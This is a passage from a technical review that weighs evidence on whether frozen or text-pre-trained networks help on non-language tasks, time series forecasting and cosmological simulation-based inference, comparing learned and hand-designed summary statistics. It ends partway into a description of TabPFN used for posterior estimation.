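In the bit memory task, the network receives five long strings of bits, then a copy of one of them with about half the bits hidden, and must restore the hidden bits. In the XOR task, it compares two short strings bit by bit. In ListOps, it computes the value of nested operations on lists of digits, such as taking the maximum. One version of CIFAR-10 divides each picture into 4 × 4 patches, and a harder one turns it into a line of 1,024 grey pixels. In the protein task, the network must choose among 1,195 folds, or types of three-dimensional shape.

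| Task | Frozen, text-trained | Frozen, random | All weights trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen model does about as well as a transformer trained entirely on the task. But several figures in the last column come from other publications or from three-layer networks, because 12-layer networks were unstable when all their weights were trained.

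The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains much of this. Lu and colleagues used 0.001 for almost every task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and chose the best rate for each method on validation data. They found that 0.001 lies just below the point where performance collapses in networks without frozen weights. With tuned rates, freezing no longer looked harmless:

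| Weights | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, text-trained | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All trained, from random weights | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All trained, from text-trained weights | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

(The ListOps scores differ from the earlier ones partly because Rothermel and colleagues fixed two faults in the data processing, which had cut off long sequences and dropped closing brackets.)

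Freezing the text-trained weights lowered scores by 10 to 13 points on every task except handwritten digits. Text pre-training still helped frozen networks on all four tasks, but tuning changed the size of the benefit. It reduced the gap between text-trained and random weights from 6.3 points to 0.5 on handwritten digits, and increased it from 2.5 to 10.5 on the pixel version of CIFAR-10. When every weight could change, text pre-training gave a large benefit only on the pixel version. So GPT-2's weights contain something useful for other kinds of data, but a network can often learn it from the new task alone.

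### Forecasting with the language model removed

The most thorough tests concern *time series*, which are measurements taken at successive times. Forecasting resembles language modelling because both involve predicting what comes next. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote the measurements as digits and had GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue the text. Without further training, the models forecast about as well as, or better than, models built for the task. Gruver and colleagues credit this partly to a bias towards simple and repetitive continuations, which suits series with seasonal cycles.

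Many later systems don't write the values out as digits. They rescale the series, cut it into patches of consecutive values, convert each patch into a list of numbers as long as a word embedding, and pass these lists through a language model whose weights are mostly frozen. A trained final layer turns the output into a forecast. *Time-LLM* (2023) takes this approach and reports that it can outperform specialised forecasters.

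In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from three forecasting systems to measure what it contributes. The systems were Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA, and OneFitsAll and CALF, which use GPT-2. They compared each system with three simplified versions: one with no language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single transformer block in its place. They measured average absolute and squared error on 13 datasets, giving 26 comparisons per system. The best simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

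These counts compare each system with the best of three simplified versions. If all four versions were equally good, a simplified one would still come first in 19 or 20 of 26 comparisons, so the OneFitsAll result suggests that the language model made no difference, not that it did harm. The Time-LLM result is also weakened by Tan and colleagues' rerun, which gave higher errors than the published ones in 15 of 16 comparisons on the eight datasets that Time-LLM's designers had also used. In nine of the 16, the published error was lower than the best simplified version's. The experiments are good evidence that the language models brought no clear benefit, but weaker evidence that they made forecasts worse.

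The full models clearly require more computation than their simplified versions. Time-LLM has 6.6 billion weights and took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, while its simplified versions have about 250,000 weights and took about two minutes. Time-LLM also took 28 times as long to produce a forecast, compared with 2.3 times for OneFitsAll and 1.2 times for CALF.

Tan and colleagues also varied the starting weights in CALF, which normally keeps GPT-2 frozen and trains small corrections to it. A version that started from random weights and trained all of them had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons, while the original had the lowest in three. When the language model was entirely frozen, text-trained weights beat random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, but never by much more than 3%. Rothermel and colleagues had found much the same with images. Text pre-training helps a frozen network,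 but training the network on the task provides most of the same benefit.

If a language model contributed special knowledge of sequences, shuffling the measurements should raise Time-LLM's error more than that of its simplified versions. On hourly readings from electricity transformers, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of the simplified versions by 50% to 56%. On weekly influenza records, though, it raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and that of the others by 73% to 77%, so Tan and colleagues' conclusion that there is no difference is a little too strong. The language model gave no consistent advantage with a tenth of the training data either. Time-LLM did about equally well with and without it, and CALF did better without its language model in 12 of 14 comparisons.

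Most of the accuracy seems to come from simple parts around the language model. A small network that rescales the series, cuts it into patches and applies one attention layer forecasted about as well as the large systems. Rescaling and patching are designed by hand, and they assume that the overall level of a series matters less than its shape and that neighbouring values belong together.

*Understanding Why Large Language Models Can Be Ineffective in Time Series Analysis* (2024) also found that random weights matched or beat text-trained ones in Time-LLM and a similar system, and attributes this to how these systems convert measurements into inputs for the language model. By contrast, *CC-Time* (2025) reports that random weights significantly lowered accuracy in its own design.

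### Larger and more varied training data

Tan and colleagues tested each system on held-out parts of the dataset it had trained on. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that this hides a language model's main advantage, its ability to handle unfamiliar data. They trained forecasters built around GPT-2 on 55 datasets at once and tested them on ten of these and on seven new ones. Together, the datasets contain more than eight billion observations.

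In one design, GPT-2 stays frozen and an attention layer first expresses each patch as a mixture of word embeddings. In the other, GPT-2 trains along with the rest of the system. The table gives absolute errors on rescaled data, averaged over the datasets in each group:

| Forecaster | Ten familiar datasets | Seven new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen GPT-2, text-trained | 0.337 | 0.454 |
| Frozen GPT-2, random weights | 0.355 | 0.525 |
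| Same design without GPT-2 | 0.339 | 0.514 |
| Trained GPT-2, from text-trained weights | 0.348 | 0.468 |
| Trained GPT-2, from random weights | 0.360 | 0.481 |
| Same design without GPT-2 | 0.365 | 0.501 |

On familiar datasets, adding the frozen text-trained model lowered the error by less than 1%, which agrees with Tan and colleagues. On new datasets it lowered the error by 12%, although about two-thirds of that gain came from one dataset, NASDAQ. Qiu and colleagues found that text-trained weights help most when the statistics of a series shift over time. Replacing GPT-2 with the stronger Qwen3 did not consistently help.

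Part of the gain may come from knowledge of English. Qiu and colleagues also gave their systems a written description of each dataset, and leaving it out made forecasts worse, especially on new datasets. A network with random weights has not yet learned what the words mean. Not every system makes use of such descriptions. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) replaced prompts with random text, and on one dataset the squared error rose only from 0.294 to 0.296 for the shortest forecasts and from 0.421 to 0.425 for the longest.

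Two studies with several authors in common reached different conclusions about whether the benefit of pre-training on text lasts. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained T5 models with 60 to 770 million weights on a large collection of time series. Models that started from random weights stopped improving early, while those that started from text-trained weights kept improving and ended with lower errors. This held for three ways of turning measurements into inputs. Further training on written instructions made T5 a better language model but a worse starting point for time series. For the first six million time-series tokens, models that started from the instruction-trained weights did worse than those that started from random weights.

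However, T5's default random weights are a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues had greatly improved them by changing the starting value of one set of factors. Riachi and colleagues used the defaults, and their larger random models did worse than their smaller ones, which suggests that these models had trouble training.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, found that text pre-training helped a 600-million-weight Qwen3 model learn to forecast much faster but gave it no lasting advantage. When all weights could change, a model with random starting weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error. After 4,096 steps, the two had similar errors, competitive with those of established forecasters. After 128 steps, the best text-trained version had an error of 20.1 on one-step forecasts, compared with 50.7 for the best version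 with random starting weights. Both did worse than ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors, which had an error of 11.9.

### Models pre-trained on time series

Pre-training on time series rather than text can also bring only modest gains. *QiYao-I* (2026) tested a forecaster for irregularly spaced measurements when only 10% of the training data were available. Compared with random starting weights, pre-training lowered squared error by 4% on one dataset and 10% on another. On a third, it lowered squared error by 0.8% but raised absolute error by 0.2%.

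Qiu and colleagues compared their frozen GPT-2 system with Chronos, UniTS and Moirai, three forecasters pre-trained only on time series. The GPT-2 system had the lowest squared error on five of the seven new datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of pre-training on text, because the systems also differ in their architectures and in the time series they trained on.

### Learned computation, scale or extra parameters

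A text-trained network can beat a random one without applying anything it learned about sequences. Its weights may have a better scale, or the random network may be an unusually bad alternative. Qiu and colleagues' results illustrate the second problem. On all 17 datasets, the system had a higher absolute error with a frozen random GPT-2 than with no GPT-2. Frozen random layers distort the input in ways the rest of the system cannot fully undo, so a text-trained network could do better just by distorting it less.

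Removing the language model avoids this problem but also makes the system smaller, while training the same architecture from random weights keeps its size. In Qiu and colleagues' second design, adding a GPT-2 with random starting weights lowered the error on new datasets from 0.501 to 0.481, and starting from weights pre-trained on text lowered it further to 0.468. About three-fifths of the total gain therefore came from the extra trainable layers.

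To test the role of scale, Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and spread as each layer of GPT-2. A model with these weights solved bit memory perfectly and closed about three-quarters of the gap between random and text-trained weights on ListOps and half of it on protein folds. On CIFAR-10, however, its accuracy was 56.5%, below the 61.7% reached with ordinary random weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that a simple change of scale cannot replace pre-training. That is reasonable for images, but learned structure can explain much less of the benefit on the other tasks. Rothermel and colleagues did not include this control, so it is unclear how well it would perform with tuned learning rates.

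Matching the mean and spread is also a crude way to match scale. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), which again found that a frozen text-trained GPT-2 beats a random one, proposes a stricter control for future work, in which each random weight matrix is given the singular values of the trained one. These are the amounts by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. The control would reproduce the amounts but not the directions, which hold what the network learned. Shuffling the weights within each layer, as researchers did with pre-pretraining on synthetic sequences, would be another useful check.

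Roger and colleagues looked for shared structure more directly. They fed Wikipedia passages to the frozen Qwen3 and plotted one weighted sum of its internal numbers at each token as a curve, with the sum's weights fitted to make the curves resemble real time series. The closest matches to the curves from 1,920 passages included 686 different real series. The count was only 54 for a network with random weights and 4 for a text-trained network given random tokens. This variety of matches required both trained weights and real text, so it is hard to explain by the scale of the network's weights alone.

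The curves were of limited use for forecasting, though. Roger and colleagues took the first half of a real series, found the curve that fitted it best, and used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last observed value, but the curves were more accurate in only 37% of cases. The text-trained network also had a clearer training signal, since the weight changes needed for different time series were similar from the first step. Roger and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this is due to the statistics of the weights.

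### Gaussian match-and-copy

Text teaches a network many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them transfers. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal instead pre-train on a task that requires one known computation. Each sequence consists of random vectors e₁, …, e_T, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and a final query vector

e = C e_m + noise,

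where m is a hidden position chosen at random. The network must predict

v = W e_{m+1} + noise,

which depends only on the vector after the match. The matrices C and W stay the same throughout training. The best strategy is to compare the query with every earlier vector, find the most similar one and copy its successor. Memorising pairs is useless because the vectors are new each time, and the matching vector looks no different from the others until the network compares it with the query.

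Transformers with at least two layers solved this by forming an induction circuit, and their error dropped sharply as the circuit appeared. Other architectures of similar size did much worse. On an easy version of the task, two-layer transformers reached the lowest possible error, about 0.01, within 2,000 training steps. After 20,000 steps, the error was still near 0.05 for the state space model S4 and between 0.2 and 0.4 for a recurrent network.

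Gonon and colleagues then froze the transformer's internal layers, replaced its input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on Omniglot's handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters with random labels from 1 to 5, followed by a copy of one of them, and the network must give that character's label. The test characters were not in the training set. The pre-trained network reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the operations needed by an identical network trained from scratch. It later reached 99%, which the other network did not reach within its budget. The training settings had been tuned for the network trained from scratch, so they did not favour the pre-trained one.

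The saving must exclude pre-training, which used about a million sequences (2,000 batches of 512), while all the training on Omniglot was limited to 128,000 (4,000 batches of 32). Pre-training would reduce the total amount of training only if many later tasks reused the same circuit.

The two tasks are also very similar. The final character is an exact copy of an earlier one, and a convolutional network had already converted each image into 512 numbers, so the transformer did not have to learn to recognise handwriting. Gonon and colleagues did not test a frozen network with random weights, or one with random weights of matching scale. The induction circuit is the most likely explanation for the saving, because the task requires exactly what the circuit does, but better-scaled weights could also have contributed.

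Lu and colleagues had tried something similar on less closely related tasks. They pre-trained a transformer on bit memory, a task that also requires finding a match and copying from it, and then froze it. The frozen transformer scored 97.8% on handwritten digits, almost as high as GPT-2. It scored 62.6% on CIFAR-10 patches, barely above a transformer with random weights, and 7.8% on protein folds, below the 9.3% scored with random weights.

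## Hand-designed and learned summaries in simulation-based inference

Cosmologists often test neural networks directly against hand-designed statistics. They use maps of the matter in the universe to estimate a few parameters, such as Ωm, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈, which measures how strongly the matter clumps. A simulator can produce a map for any values of these parameters, but inferring the parameters from a map is harder.

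### Why inference from simulations needs a summary

Bayes' rule gives the posterior for the parameters θ after seeing the data x:

p(θ|x) = p(θ) p(x|θ) / p(x),

where p(θ) is the prior. A simulator generates random datasets that follow p(x|θ), but it usually offers no way to calculate this probability, called the likelihood. That would mean adding up every random history that could have led to x.

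*Approximate Bayesian computation* is the simplest way around the problem. A researcher draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps θ if the simulated data fall within a distance ε of the real data. After many repetitions, the kept values are approximately a sample from the posterior, and the approximation improves as ε shrinks.

Close matches between simulated and observed data are rare when the data contain many numbers. For the ten flips HTHTHTHTHT, a simulator of independent flips with a uniform prior on the probability of heads reproduces the exact sequence once in 2,772 attempts on average, but it produces five heads once in 11. The number of heads is sufficient under this model, so matching on it gives the same posterior as matching on the full sequence and reduces the number of simulations by a factor of 252. For a map with a million pixels, getting a close match on the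 raw data would take far too long.

Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, give a simple example in which the method wastes most of its simulations, keeping only 30 of 2,000. They add that hand-designed summaries make the method feasible but often lose information, which leaves the parameters less certain.

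### The power spectrum and wavelet scattering

The standard summary in cosmology is the *power spectrum*. A map can be written as a sum of waves with different wavelengths and directions, and the power spectrum P(k) is the average squared height of the waves with wavenumber k, where a larger k means a shorter wave. For maps of the whole sky, the waves are functions on a sphere with heights a(ℓ, m), and the power spectrum is

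C(ℓ) = (1/(2ℓ + 1)) Σₘ |a(ℓ, m)|²,

where a larger ℓ means finer detail. The two-point correlation function contains the same kind of information in another form. It gives the excess of pairs of galaxies at each separation over the number expected if galaxies were scattered at random.

Squaring the heights discards the phases, which record where each wave's crests are. A ring of four cells with the values 2, 0, 0, 0 has the same power spectrum as one with the values 1, 1, 1, −1, although the first has a peak and the second has a dip.

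In a Gaussian random field, the phases are random and independent, so they contain no information about the parameters and the power spectrum is sufficient. The early universe was nearly Gaussian. Gravity has since pulled matter into clusters and filaments separated by large voids, and the phases now contain information that the power spectrum does not.

Nikolac, Schmidt and Tucci (2026), in *Field-level vs summaries*, measured the loss in a model where they could control it. They started from a Gaussian map δ and computed the density of galaxies as

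bδ + λ(δ² − ⟨δ²⟩) + noise,

where ⟨δ²⟩ is the average of δ², and b and λ are numbers to estimate. For comparison they also estimated the parameters from the whole map, by sampling the possible starting maps together with the parameters. This was feasible because the model has a simple likelihood once the starting map is known.

When λ = 0, the map is Gaussian, and the summaries did as well as the whole map. As λ increased, the uncertainties from the power spectrum and its three-point counterpart, the bispectrum, grew faster than those from the whole map. Adding statistics that relate up to six points recovered most of the loss. With less noise in the map, even these statistics missed much more of the map's information.

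*Wavelet scattering* is a hand-designed summary that captures some of this missing information. It applies a wavelet filter ψ₁ to the map I, takes absolute values and averages over positions. It can also apply a second filter before averaging:

S₁ = ⟨|I ⋆ ψ₁|⟩ and S₂ = ⟨||I ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂|⟩,

where ⋆ is convolution. S₁ measures how much structure there is at one scale and orientation. S₂ measures how unevenly that structure is distributed over a larger scale, which distinguishes a few dense clusters from the same amount of structure spread evenly. These are the operations of a small convolutional network whose filters a person has fixed.

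The benefit of wavelet statistics depends on how far the map is from Gaussian. In *Constraining Power of Wavelet vs. Power Spectrum Statistics for CMB Lensing*, Boone, Valogiannis and colleagues (2026) forecast how well future analyses could measure Ωm and σ₈ from gravitational lensing, the bending of light by matter. Wavelet scattering and the power spectrum performed similarly on lensing of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. When they combined these maps with the lensing of much nearer galaxies, a related wavelet statistic reduced the uncertainty on each parameter by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4. The microwave background result may understate the value of wavelets, because the simulated maps used a Gaussian field for the most distant matter.

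Boone and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the wavelet coefficients into a shorter list, with separate simulations for choosing the groups and for making the forecasts. This improved the results for wavelets but not for the power spectrum. The resulting summary is still interpretable because each number combines known coefficients.

### Learning the summary and the posterior together

A researcher can also train a network to find the summary. An *embedding network* h reduces each dataset x to a short list h(x), and a second network turns this list into a probability density q(θ|h(x)) over the parameters. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

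−E log q(θ|h(x)),

where E averages over simulated pairs of θ and x. This is the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction, with the parameters in place of the next token. It splits into three parts:

E[−log p(θ|x)] + E[log(p(θ|x) / p(θ|h(x)))] + E[log(p(θ|h(x)) / q(θ|h(x)))].

Training cannot change the first part, which depends only on the prior and the simulator. The second part is the average KL divergence between the posterior given all the data and the posterior given the summary, so it measures the information that h loses. The third part measures how far q is from the correct posterior for that summary. The second and third parts cannot be negative.

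*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Li and Tang, 2026) compares the summary function h to an encoder and the posterior estimator q to a decoder that recovers what the data reveal about θ. If q can represent the correct posterior for every possible summary, the best h is the one that loses the least information about θ. Training q for longer cannot make up for a poor h, because on average no estimate based on h(x) comes closer to the full posterior than p(θ|h(x)) does.

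Losing information makes the posterior wider on average. For a single parameter,

Var(θ|h) = E[Var(θ|x) | h] + Var(E[θ|x] | h).

The last term is the variation in the posterior mean among datasets that share a summary. In the coin example, someone who knows only that there were five heads has to allow for transition estimates as different as 5/6 and 1/6. Their posterior is wide but correct, provided they calculate it for the summary they used.

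Each simulated dataset comes with one value of θ, but the networks can learn a whole distribution because similar datasets come with different values. Dax and colleagues point out that this lets the method learn from all 2,000 simulations in their example, including those that approximate Bayesian computation would reject. After training, the same networks can analyse new datasets without further simulations.

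A simpler approach is to train a network to predict the parameters and use its predictions as the summary. With squared error as the loss, the ideal prediction is the posterior mean. This summary can lose information, since two datasets may have the same posterior mean but leave different amounts of uncertainty about the parameters.

### The number of simulations a network needs

Learned summaries replace some expert knowledge with simulations, which can take a lot of computation. In *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?*, Bairagi, Wandelt and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025) measured how many are needed in an easy case. Their network estimated five parameters from the power spectrum, given as 128 numbers per simulated universe, so it did not have to find a summary in a map.

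They compared the results with the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. A standard collection of 2,000 simulations, of which 1,500 were for training, was not enough to reach it. The network's loss approached the bound approximately as

loss = bound + c N^(−0.39),

where N is the number of training simulations and c is a constant. At this rate, halving the remaining gap takes about six times as many simulations. Bairagi and colleagues predicted that the network would need about 4,000 to extract nearly all the information. They then produced 32,768 new simulations and confirmed the prediction at the central parameter values.

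The network therefore needed thousands of simulations just to make full use of a statistic that experts had supplied. A network that starts from the map will probably need more. Conventional analysis also relies on simulations. Bairagi and colleagues used 15,000 to estimate the random variation in the power spectrum and 500 pairs to estimate how the spectrum changes with the parameters.

*C3NN-SBI* (2026) also found that the number of simulations limited its results. Its learned summary describes how the values at several points in a map vary together. When the researchers kept this summary and retrained only the inference network with twice as many simulations, the parameter estimates became significantly more certain. They also changed the type of inference network, so the extra simulations may not explain the whole gain. On the other hand, they had to shorten the summary to 20 numbers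 for this test, which could only have reduced its information.

Networks can lose information even when trained on tens of thousands of simulations. In *TopoFisher*, Biagetti, Carrière and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on Gaussian maps governed by two parameters, the strength of the fluctuations and how it varies with scale. The uncertainties on these parameters were 0.032 and 0.067, compared with theoretical minimums of 0.022 and 0.044. Since the power spectrum is a sufficient statistic for these maps, a standard formula would have come close to the minimums without any training.

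### Convolutional networks and wavelets on light cones

*Extracting Cosmological Information from Lightcone Data* (Min, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a convolutional network with three hand-designed summaries on *light cones*, simulated surveys in which more distant objects appear as they were at earlier times. Standard convolution treats every position alike, which is a poor assumption along the line of sight because time changes with distance. The researchers therefore cut each light cone into nine slices by distance and gave the network a two-dimensional map of each, 512 × 512 pixels in size.

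The three alternatives were the two-point correlation function, wavelet scattering, and the unsquared wave heights a(ℓ, m), which keep the phases. Min and colleagues shortened the last two with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated numbers with fewer combinations of them. For every method, final layers with the same design and training settings then estimated six parameters. The table gives the error on 20 test simulations and the R² for three parameters, including n_s, which describes how fluctuations in the early universe varied with scale.

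| Summary | Numbers passed to the final layers | Test error | R² for Ωm | R² for σ₈ | R² for n_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation function | 234 | 0.430 | 0.833 | 0.453 | 0.360 |
| Convolutional network | 65,536 | 0.353 | 0.868 | 0.626 | 0.405 |
| Wave heights | 1,665 | 0.294 | 0.905 | 0.706 | 0.513 |
| Wavelet scattering | 3,840 | 0.205 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.703 |

The network did better than the correlation function but worse than both other hand-designed summaries. This is not surprising, since it had only 32 simulations for training. The wavelets needed no training and had a full three-dimensional grid, while the network had only the nine slices. Min and colleagues chose the version of each model with the lowest test error, so all the scores are probably too good.

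All 52 simulations also shared the same random starting conditions. In a second test, Min and colleagues applied the trained models to 21 simulations with one set of parameter values and new starting conditions. The convolutional network's estimates varied least for five of the six parameters. For σ₈, their standard deviation was 0.013, compared with 0.024 for wavelets and 0.029 for the correlation function.

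The network's estimates of Ωm had a standard deviation of only 0.0085, but their average was 0.324 when the true value was 0.315, an error larger than the standard deviation. Measured by the variance plus the squared error of the average, the network does better than wavelets on three parameters and worse on the other three. The second test narrows the gap but does not reverse the result of the first.

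### An ensemble trained on cheap simulations

In *Low-cost neural summaries for cosmological inference*, Sáez-Casares, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave their networks far more training examples by using fast, approximate simulations. They ran 8,192 simulations at low resolution, which together took about as much computing time as eight high-resolution ones. They trained 20 convolutional networks with different depths and widths to predict the parameters, then applied them to high-resolution maps without further training.

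The researchers kept each network's outputs for Ωm and σ₈ and joined them into one list. They used 256 high-resolution simulations to learn how this list depends on the parameters and another 1,000 to measure its random variation. They applied the same procedure to the power spectrum over roughly the same range of scales. The table shows the uncertainties and the area of the joint posterior for the two parameters, both relative to those from the power spectrum.

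| Summary | Uncertainty on Ωm | Uncertainty on σ₈ | Posterior area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best single network | 1.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 19 networks | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 19 networks and power spectrum | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

One of the 20 networks failed a test of the statistical assumptions. The best single network in the table is the one with the smallest posterior area on high-resolution maps. The network with the best test score on the low-compute training simulations gave a posterior about three times as large as the power spectrum's, so good performance on the training simulator was a poor guide to performance on a better one. The networks had presumably relied on different details of the training maps, and combining their outputs made the result less dependent on any one set of details.

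Adding the power spectrum to the 19 networks reduced each uncertainty by only about 7%, so the networks had already captured most of its information, along with a lot that the power spectrum does not contain.

The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test on halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. The posterior area was 60% of the power spectrum's for the densest halo sample and 83% for the sparsest. In both analyses, the researchers varied only Ωm and σ₈, and the simulations determined how closely halos follow the underlying matter. An analysis of a real survey must also estimate how closely galaxies follow matter, and the results do not show which summary would work better in that case.

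### Random features

A summary can also be automatic without any training. In *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) compute random features of a time series. Each feature takes a short window of consecutive observations, multiplies them by random weights and applies a cosine:

φᵢ(t) = cos(Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ · xₜ₋ⱼ + αᵢ),

where the weights Ωᵢⱼ and the shift αᵢ are random and stay fixed. The summary is the average of each feature over time.

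For a simulator with p parameters, 2p + 1 such features are enough to distinguish all parameter values under the paper's assumptions. Two different parameter values are indistinguishable only if all their average features agree. That gives 2p + 1 equations in 2p unknowns, p for each parameter value, and with random features these equations almost never have a solution. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove that the estimated posterior then concentrates on the true parameters as the series gets longer and the number of simulations grows. The theorem does not imply that the posterior is as narrow as possible for a series of limited length.

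The method was tested on four simulators with two or four unknown parameters, using 10,000 simulations for each. The posteriors were about as good as those from a trained convolutional embedding network with the same type of density estimator, and took less computation. Random features averaged over time are a convolutional network with untrained filters, so this result resembles the one for textures. A person still has to choose the window length, and these time series were much simpler than maps of the universe.

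### Learned topological statistics

Biagetti and colleagues combine a hand-designed description of a map with a learned summary of that description. They gradually raise a threshold and follow the region of the map whose values lie below it. Separate pieces of this region appear and later merge, and holes open and close. A *persistence diagram* lists the thresholds at which each feature appears and disappears. A small network then learns to reduce this list to a few numbers.

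Training maximises log|F|, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*,

F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

J describes how the average summary changes with the parameters, and Σ describes the summary's random variation around that average. A summary scores well if its average changes a lot with the parameters and its random variation is small. With two parameters, raising log|F| by 2 shrinks the area of uncertainty by a factor of about 2.7.

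The researchers compared several summaries on simulated lensing maps. They trained the learned ones with a fast simulator and measured log|F| on its maps, then on maps from a second simulator that approximates gravity. They also trained a posterior estimator over a wide range of parameter values and calculated a similar score from the width of its posteriors.

| Summary | First simulator | Second simulator | Posterior |
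|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 13.8 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Counts of peaks | 17.1 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Wavelet scattering | 19.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Topology with learned summary | 21.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Topology with learned filters and summary | 21.5 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| Unrestricted convolutional network | 22.4 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

The unrestricted network had the best score on the simulator it was trained on and the worst on the other two tests. Biagetti and colleagues conclude that a topological description makes learned summaries more robust. The version with learned filters also did much worse on the second simulator, which supports their view that freely learned filters can fit details specific to one simulator.

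However, the comparison put the unrestricted network at a disadvantage. The researchers recalculated the last compression step for the topological summaries on the second simulator, but left the network's two outputs fixed. They had also trained the network only near one set of parameter values, so its poor posterior score does not show how well a network trained over the whole range would do.

The learned topological summary's high score on the second simulator is also less useful than it looks. The summary constrained Ωm and σ₈ to a small joint area because it measured one combination of them extremely well, but its uncertainties on the separate parameters were 0.063 and 0.095, larger than the power spectrum's 0.046 and 0.086. In the posterior test, its lead over wavelet scattering was smaller than the variation between random seeds.

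### What a fair comparison needs

Each summary should go through the same *inference head*, the part of the analysis that turns a summary into a posterior, because changing the head alone can greatly change the result. In the second test by Min and colleagues, the correlation function gave an uncertainty on Ωm of 0.0178 with the neural head and 0.0115 with a conventional likelihood analysis. But the conventional analysis also estimated n_s as 1.07 when the true value was 0.965, an error of nearly seven times its stated uncertainty. A narrow posterior is therefore an advantage only if tests on simulations with known parameters show that it contains the true values as often as it should.

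*Towards Practical Field-Level Inference for Weak Lensing* (2026) follows this principle by training the same kind of neural posterior estimator on the power spectrum as on its learned summary. The estimator's settings can still differ between summaries, because a list of 20 numbers may need a different learning rate or network size than a list of 2,000. Nikolac and colleagues found that the width of the posterior depended on the choice of network, so they tuned the network separately for each summary while keeping the number of simulations fixed.

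The simulation budget should include all simulations needed to train the embedding network, fit the posterior and choose the settings. A comparison at several budgets would show whether a network such as Min and colleagues' can match wavelets with more simulations, and how many it needs. When some simulations take longer than others, computing time is a better measure of the budget than the number of simulations. The 8,192 faster simulations of Sáez-Casares and colleagues add little computing time, since the 256 high-resolution ones used by both summaries took about 30 times as long.

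As with textures, the natural control is an untrained network with the same architecture. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's random features serve as this control for time series, but Sáez-Casares and colleagues did not include one. Their networks also average local features over the whole map, so 19 networks with random weights might already capture some of the information missing from the power spectrum.

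Finally, researchers should test the learned and hand-designed summaries together. In principle, the combined summary contains at least as much information as either one alone. If adding the hand-designed statistic to the learned summary makes the posterior much narrower, the learned summary lacks information that the statistic captures. If adding the learned summary to the hand-designed statistic changes nothing, the learned summary probably contains nothing new. But a longer summary is harder to learn from, and with few simulations it can give a worse posterior than either part alone, so a lack of improvement is weaker evidence than a clear gain.

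## Pre-trained encoders as ready-made summary statistics

In the cosmology comparisons, networks learned their summaries from simulations of the model under study. Using a frozen encoder already trained on other data would make many of those simulations unnecessary. But the encoder was not trained for the new task, so it may discard information that the task needs.

### TabPFN and its direct use

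TabPFN is a transformer pre-trained on synthetic tables. To make each table, its designers generated a random *structural causal model*, a set of rules that compute some columns from others and add noise. The network receives up to 2,048 complete rows, T, and one more row x₀ whose target value y₀ is missing. Training minimises

−E log q(y₀ | x₀, T),

where q is the probability density that the network gives and E averages over tables. The best possible q is a Bayesian prediction whose prior is the generator of random tables. The inductive bias therefore comes largely from the kinds of table that the designers chose to generate.

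TabPFN's weights stay fixed after pre-training. Given a new table, it predicts the missing targets from the rows that have targets. It works well on tables with up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

Simulations fit this format. Each row holds one simulated dataset, and the target is a parameter that produced it. Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN in this way to estimate posteriors without training a network. (Later work calls the method NPE-PFN.) TabPFN predicts only one number at a time, so they split the posterior for D parameters into

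p(θ₁, …, θ_D | x) = p(θ₁ | x) · p(θ₂ | θ₁, x) · … · p(θ_D | θ₁, …, θ_{D−1}, x).

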